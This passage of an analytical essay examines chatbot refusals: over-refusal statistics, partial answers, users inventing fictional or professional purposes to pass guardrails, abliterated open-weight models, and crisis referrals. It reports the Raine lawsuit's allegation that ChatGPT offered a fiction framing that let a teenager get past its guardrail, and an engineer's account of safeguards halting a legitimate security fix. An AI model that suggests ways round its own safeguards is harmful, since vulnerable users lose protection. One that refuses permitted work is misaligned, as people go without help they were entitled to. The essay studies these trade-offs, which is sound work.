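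The effect on what people are persuaded to do is smaller still. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of −0.05 for the effect of forceful language on persuasion by way of anger. These correlations show weaker persuasion, and a person can ignore advice to stop smoking without smoking more. The correlations therefore don't support the claim in Hong Kong Baptist University's press release *Ditch the directives* that forceful language drives people "to do the exact opposite of what is requested".

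*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that the results varied widely. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the link between reactance and weaker persuasion was consistent but "relatively weak". In an experiment with chatbots that gave people feedback on their behaviour, a direct style produced both more reactance and weaker intentions to change than a polite one, though people found the polite chatbot unengaging.

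All of this research concerns messages that tell people what to do. A refusal may provoke more reactance than those messages, since it withholds something, or less, since the user can easily look elsewhere. Refusals that pass judgement on the request are the closest parallel. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the wording of refusals, including replies that call a request inappropriate or illegal and others that recommend a morally better one. Developers have good reason to avoid such language when it adds nothing, but the persuasion studies suggest that changing it would have a modest effect.

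### When the request was harmless

Over-refusal, where a chatbot refuses a harmless request, has no safety benefit for people's reactions to undo. It only affects a user who meant no harm. At best, the user rephrases the question and gets the answer a minute later. Getting around the guardrail does damage when a request is dangerous, but here it reduces the inconvenience to the user.

Pasch found that 70 per cent of ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena were replies to prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag. These prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The refusals were not necessarily all mistakes, because the filter covers only certain kinds of content and can miss things. The models are also old. In users' votes, ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time when the filter had flagged the prompt, 7 per cent when it had not, and 15 per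 cent when the prompt was about illegal activity. People seem somewhat more willing to accept a refusal when they can see the reason for it.

Over-refusal is hard to detect from user behaviour. If harmless users behaved like the average user in Kireyev's logs, about six in seven would send nothing more in that conversation after a refusal. Someone who had given up on a crime might also stop there, so a company that counted every abandoned request as harm prevented would include harmless requests, such as a student's questions about chemistry.

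People who are idly curious may give up more easily than people with a harmful plan, because they have less reason to persist. A refusal that is easy to get past could therefore turn away mainly harmless users. Kireyev's logs don't record what people intended, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Developers can reduce over-refusal by training a model to limit what its answer contains rather than to guess why the user is asking. An employee who protects a company's network and a hacker who wants to get into it can both ask how companies prevent intrusions. A model trained this way explains the subject to either of them but leaves out details that would do serious harm if misused. OpenAI introduced a version of this approach in 2025 under the name "safe-completions".

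The expected harm from answering a request is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that the person asking means harm and *h* is the harm that the answer would let such a person do. A model that refuses suspicious people has to estimate *p* from a short message, and users can lower the estimate by inventing a good reason. Limiting what the answer contains reduces *h* for everyone. The researchers who posed as teenagers would have gained nothing by claiming to be preparing a presentation, because the claim would not have changed what the answer could contain.

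If a model ignored all explanations, people with good reasons for needing the missing details could not get the extra help that simulated users in *Useless but Safe?* got by explaining themselves. Developers can compromise by having the model answer most questions regardless of motive and ask for evidence of a user's role when the details are dangerous, but then they have to check the evidence.

Partial compliance is the refusal style closest to this approach. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used it less often than other refusal styles. They also tested reward models, which score possible replies during training and so influence what a chatbot learns to say. These often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles, even though people had liked it best. The models are no longer current, but the result shows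 how training can push a chatbot away from the replies its users prefer.

The main objection is that a partial answer can still help a determined person. They can learn from a general account of a process what to look up next, and someone who already has most of the necessary skill may need nothing more. They can also ask for different parts in separate conversations, then combine answers that may each be harmless into what the model would have withheld from a single request.

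Whether partial answers reduce harm more than refusals depends on how much harm they prevent and how people respond to them. In the earlier model's mild case, a guardrail that stops 90 per cent of harmful requests cuts harm by 49 per cent. Suppose the chatbot instead gives partial answers to those requests, preventing 80 per cent of the harm that full answers would have enabled, and the offset falls from 46 to 20 per cent because fewer people try again. Harm then falls by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent. If the partial answers prevent only half of the harm, the cut is 36 per cent, which is less than refusals achieve. With a 20 per cent offset, partial answers have to prevent a little over two thirds of the harm to match refusals.

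These figures are invented, and the assumption about the offset is the least certain part. Partial answers frustrated people less in an experiment, but none of these studies measured whether people were also less likely to rephrase the request or try another chatbot. The harm prevented will also vary by subject. Leaving out the exact quantities may make instructions for a poison useless to a beginner, but a general description of a scam may be all a fraudster needs.

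Partial compliance can also mislead honest users. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that looks cooperative and doesn't mention that anything is missing. Participants rated these replies as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could mistake a deliberately vague answer for a complete one and get hurt.

A chatbot could avoid this by stating what it has left out. That might annoy users by drawing attention to the restriction, but the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that an open partial answer would still be much more popular than a refusal. In Pasch's analysis, replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task, often partially or cautiously, beat ordinary answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for ethical refusals.

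## Do blocked users disguise the request or go elsewhere?

The wording of a refusal can help a user work out how to disguise a blocked request. The user learns very little from a bare refusal. If the chatbot explains that it does not discuss the subject for personal use, the user learns that the stated purpose matters. If it adds that it could help with a novel or a training course, the user also learns which purpose to claim.

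Keeping the rule secret only slows people down. Suppose a request has five believable purposes and the chatbot accepts one of them. A user who tries them in random order will need three attempts on average, each taking a few seconds. Explaining the rule saves that user two messages on average. It may save an honest user much more, because they may not realise that they need to give their reason for asking.

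Explaining the rule gives users less help in evading it when the chatbot limits everyone's answers in the same way, because they have no reason to invent a purpose. They can still try to disguise the request, but that usually takes more effort than inventing a job.

### Raine v. OpenAI

One lawsuit alleges that a chatbot suggested the disguise itself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for damages and a court order requiring better safeguards. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT offered to help with a question about suicide if it was for fiction. When Raine asked for more, they say, the chatbot first gave him crisis resources but answered after he claimed a fictional purpose. They argue that the earlier offer had taught him how to get past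 the guardrail.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. The company also argues that he broke its terms of use.

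OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is an output measure of how often the chatbot urged him to get help, not whether any of those messages influenced him. The family's lawyers also rely on output measures, alleging that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If that is right, the company had much better evidence of his state of mind than his stated purpose. A guardrail that considered those earlier messages would have been harder to get past with a single false claim.

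The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to stay in the conversation and help the user feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. They call the new instructions contradictory and want firmer safeguards. The family does not argue that refusals made matters worse, so even if a court accepts their whole account, the case would be an example of a guardrail that failed rather than one that backfired.

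The litigation is ongoing. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raine case with 11 others; OpenAI supported this and Adam's father objected. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

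### How relabelling can spread

Users with harmless purposes sometimes have a reason to disguise their requests too. A student who asks about a poison for an essay and gets a refusal may try again, claiming to be a nurse. If enough people do this, the company can no longer learn much from users' stated purposes. It may then demand more detail or refuse more often, which gives more users with harmless purposes a reason to disguise their requests.

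Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000 requests about a risky subject, of which 20 are harmful, and that it answers only people who mention a professional purpose. These invented figures show what could happen as users learn the rule:

| | Before relabelling spreads | After it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that mention a professional purpose | 588 of 980 | 931 of 980 |
| Harmful requests that mention one | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
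| Harmful share of requests that mention one | 0.2% | 2% |
| Harmful share of requests that do not | 4.6% | 2% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 392 | 49 |

At first the rule blocks nearly all harmful requests, though it also turns away 392 harmless users. Once relabelling spreads, the rule turns few people away but blocks almost no harmful requests. The stated purpose is then useless as evidence, because 2 per cent of requests are harmful whether or not the user mentions a profession.

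The stated purpose loses its value when harmful users also claim a professional purpose. They have at least as much reason as honest users to learn the trick, and they can pick it up from advice that honest users post online. If only the harmless users had changed what they said, 19 of the 68 requests without a professional purpose (28 per cent) would have been harmful, and the rule would have become more accurate.

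The company then has no good way to tighten the rule. If it refuses all 1,000 requests, it turns away 980 harmless users. If it asks for more detail, such as an employer's name, dishonest users can invent that too, while honest users without an employer have to lie or go without an answer.

Studies of AI systems cover only parts of this loop. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study would have met fewer refusals if they had left out their authorised role, and the simulated users in *Useless but Safe?* benefited from giving a purpose. Neither study measured whether real users changed what they said over time. Researchers have studied this kind of behaviour for longer on social media.

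### Moderated tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags people used to share content promoting eating disorders. For other tags it kept the results but added a warning and links to sources of help. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises a study, led by the doctoral student Stevie Chancellor, of 2.5 million such posts from 2011 to 2014. Users largely stopped using the banned tags and switched to misspelled versions. The 17 moderated tags had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

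Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30 per cent more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggests that the ban made this content easier to find. Before the ban, a search led only to the tag a person typed, but afterwards it brought up dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not banned.

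The university's headline, that banning words "makes it worse", goes further than these figures justify. The most committed members were probably also the most likely to learn the new tags, and their posts might have attracted more attention anyway. Instagram was also growing quickly, so later posts had a larger potential audience. Likes and comments leave out anyone who lost touch with the community when the familiar tags stopped working. To show that the ban backfired, researchers would have to compare people's health with and without it.

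The evidence that users adapted is much stronger. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed more than two million posts and found that spelling variation in the community became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive language also helps online communities build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders, so some members might have adopted odd spellings even without moderation.

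Instagram users who misspelled banned tags needed other members to recognise the new spellings, so moderators could find them too and extend the ban. A chatbot user can instead give a false reason for a request in a private conversation, where it can look exactly like a true one. But anyone who saw a new tag on Instagram could copy it at once, while chatbot users have to discover a reason that works for themselves or read about it elsewhere.

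The Georgia Tech team proposed leaving the tags searchable and either putting links to help organisations on the results page or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to misspell the tags, although they could ignore the links.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians did not regain normal access until late April. The sudden ban gave researchers a rare chance to study whether blocked users go elsewhere, because they could compare Italians' behaviour before and after it with behaviour in other countries.

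Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that people were getting round the block. They examined Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52 points higher than expected from the pattern in other EU countries, on a 100-point scale of relative interest. The average increase over the week was 21 points. They also examined use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using Tor's bridges, which are entry points designed to be hard to block, rose by about 9 per cent, while the number using its ordinary entry points barely changed.

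The extra VPN searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpreted this as a sign that people had regained access to ChatGPT, but people who had given up would also have stopped searching. Neither measure shows how many ChatGPT users evaded the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the earlier paper, describes the evidence of circumvention as tentative.

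Another way to look for evasion is to check whether the ban affected people's work, since a ban that everyone evaded should have had little lasting effect. The results conflict. The 2023 paper reported that programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two working days, then recovered. The 2024 paper, which analysed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other countries, found that less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an immediate 8.7 per cent fall in productivity.

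None of these results can show how many people lost access. A small effect could mean that people evaded the ban, that they switched to tools that remained available (such as GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard), or that ChatGPT had made little difference to their work.

*Beyond Code* points out that circumvention also distorts the estimates, because the researchers have to count Italians who used a VPN as people affected by the ban. If a third of Italian users had kept their access this way, a measured fall of 8.7 per cent would imply a fall of about 13 per cent among those who lost access. The same problem can arise in any guardrail test where some people in the guarded group get round the guardrail.

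A national ban is also a limited guide to refusals. Italians with a VPN went back to the same ChatGPT, so any harmful request would have done the same harm as before. In the offset formula, *r* would be one, so this kind of displacement could not make a restriction backfire, however many people took part. A refusal trained into ChatGPT applies in every country, so a VPN doesn't get around it. A user who wants a different answer has to rephrase the request or find a different model.

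### Age limits

A VPN helps users avoid an age check that only one country requires. When Britain began requiring age checks for online pornography in July 2025, children had a reason to use VPNs, but so did adults who did not want to show identification. A rise in VPN use after such a law would suggest that people were avoiding the checks, but it would not show how many were children. Surveys of children before and after the change would be more informative.

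Companies face a similar problem when they set their own limits. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, restricted minors' use of its service in late 2025. A teenager can respond by claiming to be an adult, moving to another companion app or spending less time with chatbots. All three reduce the number of minors the company records, but only the last reduces the teenager's chatbot use. To distinguish them, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across services.

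### Models without guardrails

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer or a rented one. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add separate filters, and can alter the model so that it stops refusing requests. Some of these altered models are known as "abliterated". The original developer cannot undo the change or see how people use the copy, so these models are an obvious alternative for someone whose request another system has blocked.

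How much this matters depends on how useful the other model is. If it answers every request, but its instructions do half as much harm as those the guarded system would give without its guardrail, *r* is 0.5. In the strong case from the earlier table, where 60 per cent of blocked users move elsewhere, the offset would then fall from 111 to 45 per cent. *r* can also rise above one, because the other model gives better instructions, because a user asks for more once nothing is refused, or because the user loses protections that the first service provided, such as monitoring or referrals to a crisis line.

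The number of altered models online is a poor measure of displacement. One model may appear many times in different sizes and file formats, and downloads do not show why people wanted it. Figures on the overall use of open-weight models are even less informative, because many firms choose these models for being cheap and easy to customise, and may never have had trouble with a refusal. Better evidence would be a rise in the use of open-weight models among people who work on a subject just after a major AI company tightened its rules on it, with no similar rise among other people.

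Some people switch models because of guardrails. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy ways to improve the security of a product they were working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but its safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer turned to open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, and says these confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

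This is one angry person's account, so it can't show how common the experience is, but it does show why displacement isn't always harmful. Moving to another model allowed the engineer to fix the flaw, so the main losses were time and, for Anthropic, a customer. In Anthropic's records, though, the episode might have looked like an attacker giving up.

The engineer also argues that criminals use models without safeguards, so the restrictions hinder only defenders. This would be true if every blocked attacker switched and lost nothing by doing so (*m* and *r* both equal to one). If every blocked attacker switched but the other model were only half as useful to them, the guardrail would still prevent half the harm they would have done with the guarded model. The engineer's argument will become stronger if unrestricted models catch up with guarded ones.

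### Verified access for professionals

AI companies' main answer to complaints like this is to let professionals prove who they are. Anthropic lets people who do security work apply for an exemption from some safeguards. Those it approves should no longer have to show in every conversation that their intentions are good.

Verification can interrupt the relabelling loop. Anyone can claim to be a security engineer, but a false identity takes effort to obtain and may expose the user to prosecution. In the earlier example, the stated purpose became useless once 19 of the 20 harmful users had learned to give it. If only one of them could pass verification, along with half of the 980 harmless users, about 0.2 per cent of verified requests would be harmful, and the company could safely answer most of them. It could also withdraw access from anyone who misused it.

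The other half of the harmless users would still face the guardrail. The engineer objected to handing over an identity document, losing any exemption from the AI company's data retention rules and waiting several business days for a decision, with no guarantee of approval. A business responding to an attack can't wait that long. Students, volunteers and self-employed people may also struggle to prove their role. If an AI company uses verification to justify stricter rules for everyone else, these users will have more reason to leave.

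Companies could avoid some of these problems by approving whole organisations in advance, so that staff already have access when an emergency comes. They would still have to monitor verified accounts, because attackers would have more reason to steal them.

Verification also suits some subjects much better than others. An employer can confirm that someone works in network security, but novelists have no comparable credential. Asking people in distress for a passport could stop them from talking about their distress. On those subjects, a company has to limit what the answers contain or judge the user's situation from the rest of the conversation.

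## What happens when a chatbot sends a person in crisis to outside help?

When a user mentions suicide, today's chatbots nearly always reply with a referral, such as a crisis line number. The trained person who answers can listen, judge the danger and send help if necessary. But the referral protects the user only if they get in touch, and many people don't.

Ignoring a referral is different from getting round a refusal. If someone ignores the helpline number and the conversation carries on as before, the referral hasn't helped them, but it hasn't left them worse off. A referral backfires only if it leaves people with less help overall, for example because they feel rejected and stop telling anyone how they feel.

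### How many people follow a referral?

Search engines provide some of the clearest figures. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on an advertisement for the US national suicide hotline that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed it 16,505 times to people who searched for phrases related to suicide. They clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, or about one call for every 163 displays.

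The share of people who called was probably higher than that, because one person may search many times. Google also shows its own hotline banner above the results of some searches, and the count excludes calls prompted by that banner. But some of the 101 callers might have found the number without the advertisement.

A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, included a randomised trial that tested only the web page people reached after clicking an advertisement. Half got a general page and half got one tailored to their age. Everyone in the trial had seen an advertisement, so the trial can't show how many people sought help because of one.

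In the Australian figures, people who searched for phrases such as "suicide help" clicked on 6.3 per cent of the advertisements they saw, compared with 3.5 per cent for people who searched for phrases such as "I want to die". This pattern fits what psychologists call help negation, the tendency of people with suicidal thoughts to refuse or avoid help. The difference may also arise because people click more on advertisements that match their search, and these advertisements offered help without using the word "suicide".

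Some people also drop out at later steps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, includes a study of callers to the US hotline who were suicidal or in crisis and whom the hotline had referred to mental health care. According to the review, 44 per cent of them used that care.

None of these people had come from a chatbot. Someone already describing their feelings to a chatbot may be more willing to call than someone searching, or less willing because they already have something to talk to. Either way, a chatbot's designers should expect many users to decline the referral.

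### What chatbots do when the user says no

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 clinician-written statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

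Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7 per cent it came in the first reply. Nepal and colleagues counted how many refusals each chatbot answered with another referral before it stopped recommending help. The averages ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27 per cent of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

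A chatbot that stops recommending a crisis line has not necessarily stopped dealing with the danger, as these six examples show:

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked what stood in the way | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 1.6% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
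| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

The last column is a percentage of conversations, and the others are percentages of replies to a user's refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked but nearly always dropped the referral immediately. It then raised outside help again in three quarters of its conversations after the user had changed the subject, so its score of 0.01 overstates how willing it was to drop the matter.

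Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and when the user declined, it replied that it was there and "not going anywhere". This worries Nepal and colleagues because courses on responding to a suicidal friend teach ordinary people to connect the friend with help, not to become the main source of it. But the scripted refusals may have encouraged such replies. In the first, the user says "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and in the second, the user calls the chatbot the only one they can talk to.

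The chatbots also adjusted only slightly to the degree of danger. They sustained an average of 4.27 refusals when the user had declared an intention to die, compared with 3.01 when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The degree of danger made more difference to whether they came back to the subject later, which they did in 68 per cent of the most serious cases and 40 per cent of the least serious.

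Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less each time. The drop was tiny for the two Claude models, which were already close to zero, small for Gemini Flash, and about half for OpenAI's two models. The newer OpenAI models still asked about safety in at least 97 per cent of replies to a refusal, but they advised users less often to put dangerous items out of reach. For GPT Sol, the rate of such advice fell from 95 to 65 per cent. The audit cannot show why the newer versions persist less.

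The study also can't show whether persisting is good. A tenth referral might finally persuade someone to seek help, or it might make them end the conversation, but nobody in the study was in danger or could seek help. The number of refusals sustained therefore measures only what the chatbot did, as does OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case.

The simulated user was also unusually stubborn. It used the same scripted refusals in every conversation, never softened and ignored the chatbots' questions about its safety. A real person might answer one, giving the chatbot a reason to recommend help again. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models through a programming interface, without the hidden instructions and extra safety software that companies often add to their apps. A language model classified the replies, and one person checked a sample of 100. That matters little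 for the counts of referrals, on which two different models agreed 98.6 per cent of the time, but it makes the figures for subtler behaviour less certain.

### Asking what stands in the way

Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0 per cent) asked what was stopping them. Two randomised trials suggest that asking could help, though their results differ on how much.

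The first study took place on Koko, an app where people help each other with stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* followed 1,580 users whose posts had triggered the app's crisis detector in 2017. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app asked half of them how likely they were to use one, and those who were reluctant could pick their reasons from a menu and read a short reply to each. Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had used any of the services.

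Among those who answered, 48.9 per cent of the group with the extra questions said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8 per cent of the others. That is one more person for every 11 who got the questions. However, only 41 per cent of participants answered. If nobody else had used a service, the figures would be 20.5 and 16.1 per cent. The results also rely on people's own reports, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

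In the trial group that got the extra questions, 43 per cent of those who had said they were not likely to use a service later reported using one. Some of them may have changed their minds because of the replies they read, but it would still be a mistake for a chatbot to treat one refusal as final.

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, tried something similar with less success. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70 per cent score high, but fewer than 10 per cent of test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts to two groups. Both groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. One group then got a message addressing each person's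 reason, with quotations from counsellors and from a person who had sought help, while the other got general advice.

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1 per cent of those given the tailored message followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7 per cent of those given general advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of calling later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Because the study was anonymous, nobody could check whether they called.

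Both groups followed the link far more often than visitors normally do. Perhaps being asked for a reason made people reconsider, and the tailored reply added nothing. The rate may also have been high because these people had volunteered for a study and the last page offered only two buttons, one for the helpline and one to leave. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group that was not asked for a reason.

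Over half of the reluctant users in the Koko trial just wanted to chat, while the most common reason in the Dutch trial was that participants thought their problems weren't serious enough. A single standard reply can't address both reasons, but a chatbot could ask why someone is reluctant in one sentence.

### How users and clinicians see it

The trials measured what people did after a referral. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how it feels. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health workers in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the workers. Their term "refusal" includes replies that steer the user to another topic or to professional help. They divide the experience into five phases, beginning before the refusal.

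In the first phase, people form expectations. One user had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbots and heard friends describe wonderful conversations, so he came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it declined to discuss something, he was angry, because a friend would not have done that. The professionals thought such expectations were dangerous, since a chatbot can seem to be a doctor one minute and a romantic partner the next. Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before the user has confided in them.

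In the second phase, something sets off the guardrail. One user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, which it had not done when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. The referral was unnecessary and made him feel watched. He said he was unsure what "they" would do with the information, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. Clinicians said they would first ask what lay behind a worrying remark. If someone had suicidal thoughts, they would ask about plans and means, and respond more strongly as the answers became more serious.

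The third phase is the wording of the reply. One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She still came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because with a refusal she could at least tell what was happening. A clinician feared that a hopeless person would conclude, "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

In the fourth phase, the chatbot points to outside help. Some users found this useless or insulting. The man who had mentioned his drinking said he owned a telephone and knew doctors existed. But the user who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A person who has no insurance or has had a bad experience with a crisis line may find the same advice much harder to follow.

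The final phase is what people do after the chatbot refuses. Some accepted the refusal once they had calmed down. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which she found less deep but willing to guide her. She lost little by switching if Gemini handled her problem well, but if she had been in danger, Gemini would have been responding without the information she had given ChatGPT.

The clinicians generally supported referrals, even though they recognised most of these problems. They argued that nobody can predict what a chatbot will say or how a distressed person will take it. A professional can see the person, notice a change of mood and draw on training that the chatbot lacks. One psychologist accepted that a referral might make a user feel abandoned, but said that they might misread any other reply too, so it is best to choose the one that leads to a human being.

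This argument is strongest when the danger is immediate, because an unwanted phone number does a safe person little harm and may save someone else's life. It is weaker for a remark about alcohol and tiredness. It also holds only if the person can reach a professional and the referral doesn't make them less willing to try. One of the clinicians said that a bare crisis number can feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and proposed asking which of two services the user would prefer, so that they still have a choice.

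The two groups' ratings differed less than their comments might suggest. They rated the effects of refusals in sample scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, on either side of the midpoint of 4. With so few people and such varied answers, the gap could easily be due to chance. Together, the groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the accounts of people who were angry at first and grateful later.

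Tang and colleagues took the scenarios from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings probably make refusals look worse than they usually are. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Users may also feel cut off less often now than when the survey was done in August 2025, because in the 2026 audit, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82 per cent of their replies to a refusal.

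### When reassurance interrupts therapy

A more radical criticism is that safety training can make a chatbot's reply harmful even when the user accepts it. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, citing treatments that ask people to face what distresses them.

In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail, often as if it were happening now. The therapist keeps them focused on the memory so that they learn from experience that they can bear the distress. If a patient shakes while describing a car crash, the therapist may ask only for a numerical rating of their distress. Telling the patient that they are safe, or asking them to concentrate on their breathing, lets them turn away from the memory and can strengthen the habit of avoidance that the treatment is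 meant to break.

Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from artificial therapy conversations and report three kinds of mistake. Models interrupted the patient's account of a memory to calm them, treated the memory as a present emergency, or inserted crisis numbers into the therapy exercise. When one patient recalled a hostage situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite advised them to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. The judges flagged 274 insertions of crisis resources, including 139 by that model and two by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

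The paper highlights a "crisis cliff", a collapse in the quality of replies when the patient is in the greatest danger. That finding is based on only six of the 250 moments, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet at this level, 0.72 and 0.33 out of 1. Comparing the two largest groups is more reliable. Average scores for therapeutic appropriateness were lower in the 175 moments when the patient seemed to be getting worse than in the 57 moments of ordinary distress. They fell from 0.80 to about 0.6 for two of the models, from 0.69 to 0.48 for a third, and only from 0.95 to 0.90 for Sonnet.

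Even these scores depend heavily on which model gives them. Three language models rated the replies, with no human clinicians, and they agreed poorly about what was appropriate. One gave an average of 0.52 and another 0.90. Suhas and colleagues say the stricter model recognised the rules of exposure therapy, while the more lenient one rated the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. That may be right, but experienced therapists would need to confirm it.

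A second test used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well. The researchers then added statements of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 harmless exercises about topics such as housework and sleep. Two models carried on almost exactly as before. A third often left the exercise unfinished, and the fourth, Sonnet, added safety messages in 31 per cent of cases.

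Suhas and colleagues are least convincing when they count Sonnet's messages as interference. A client who mentions thoughts of self-harm has raised something more urgent than the housework, and the clinicians in Tang and colleagues' study would have asked about it. Sonnet typically completed the exercise and then checked on the client, which looks closer to good practice than ignoring what the client said.

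The second test also undermines the claim of a general pattern. The paper reports that the models rank in the same order in both treatments, but the order differs in its figures. Sonnet did best in exposure therapy but was only third in the harder cognitive exercises, which barely affected Qwen and Gemini, though both often interrupted exposure. If safety training were the common cause, it would have to disrupt different treatments in different models. The researchers would have needed to compare models with and without such training to show that it is the cause at all. A model may also interrupt exposure because its training data contains far more everyday comforting than exposure therapy.

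Despite these objections, it still holds that reassurance and crisis numbers are wrong for some moments in some treatments, so a company that sells a chatbot for exposure therapy can't rely on a general model's safety behaviour. This doesn't mean a general chatbot should drop that behaviour. Someone who describes an attack to it in the present tense may be doing a therapy exercise or may be in danger, and usually no therapist is present who knows which.

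### Do people say less once they fear an intervention?

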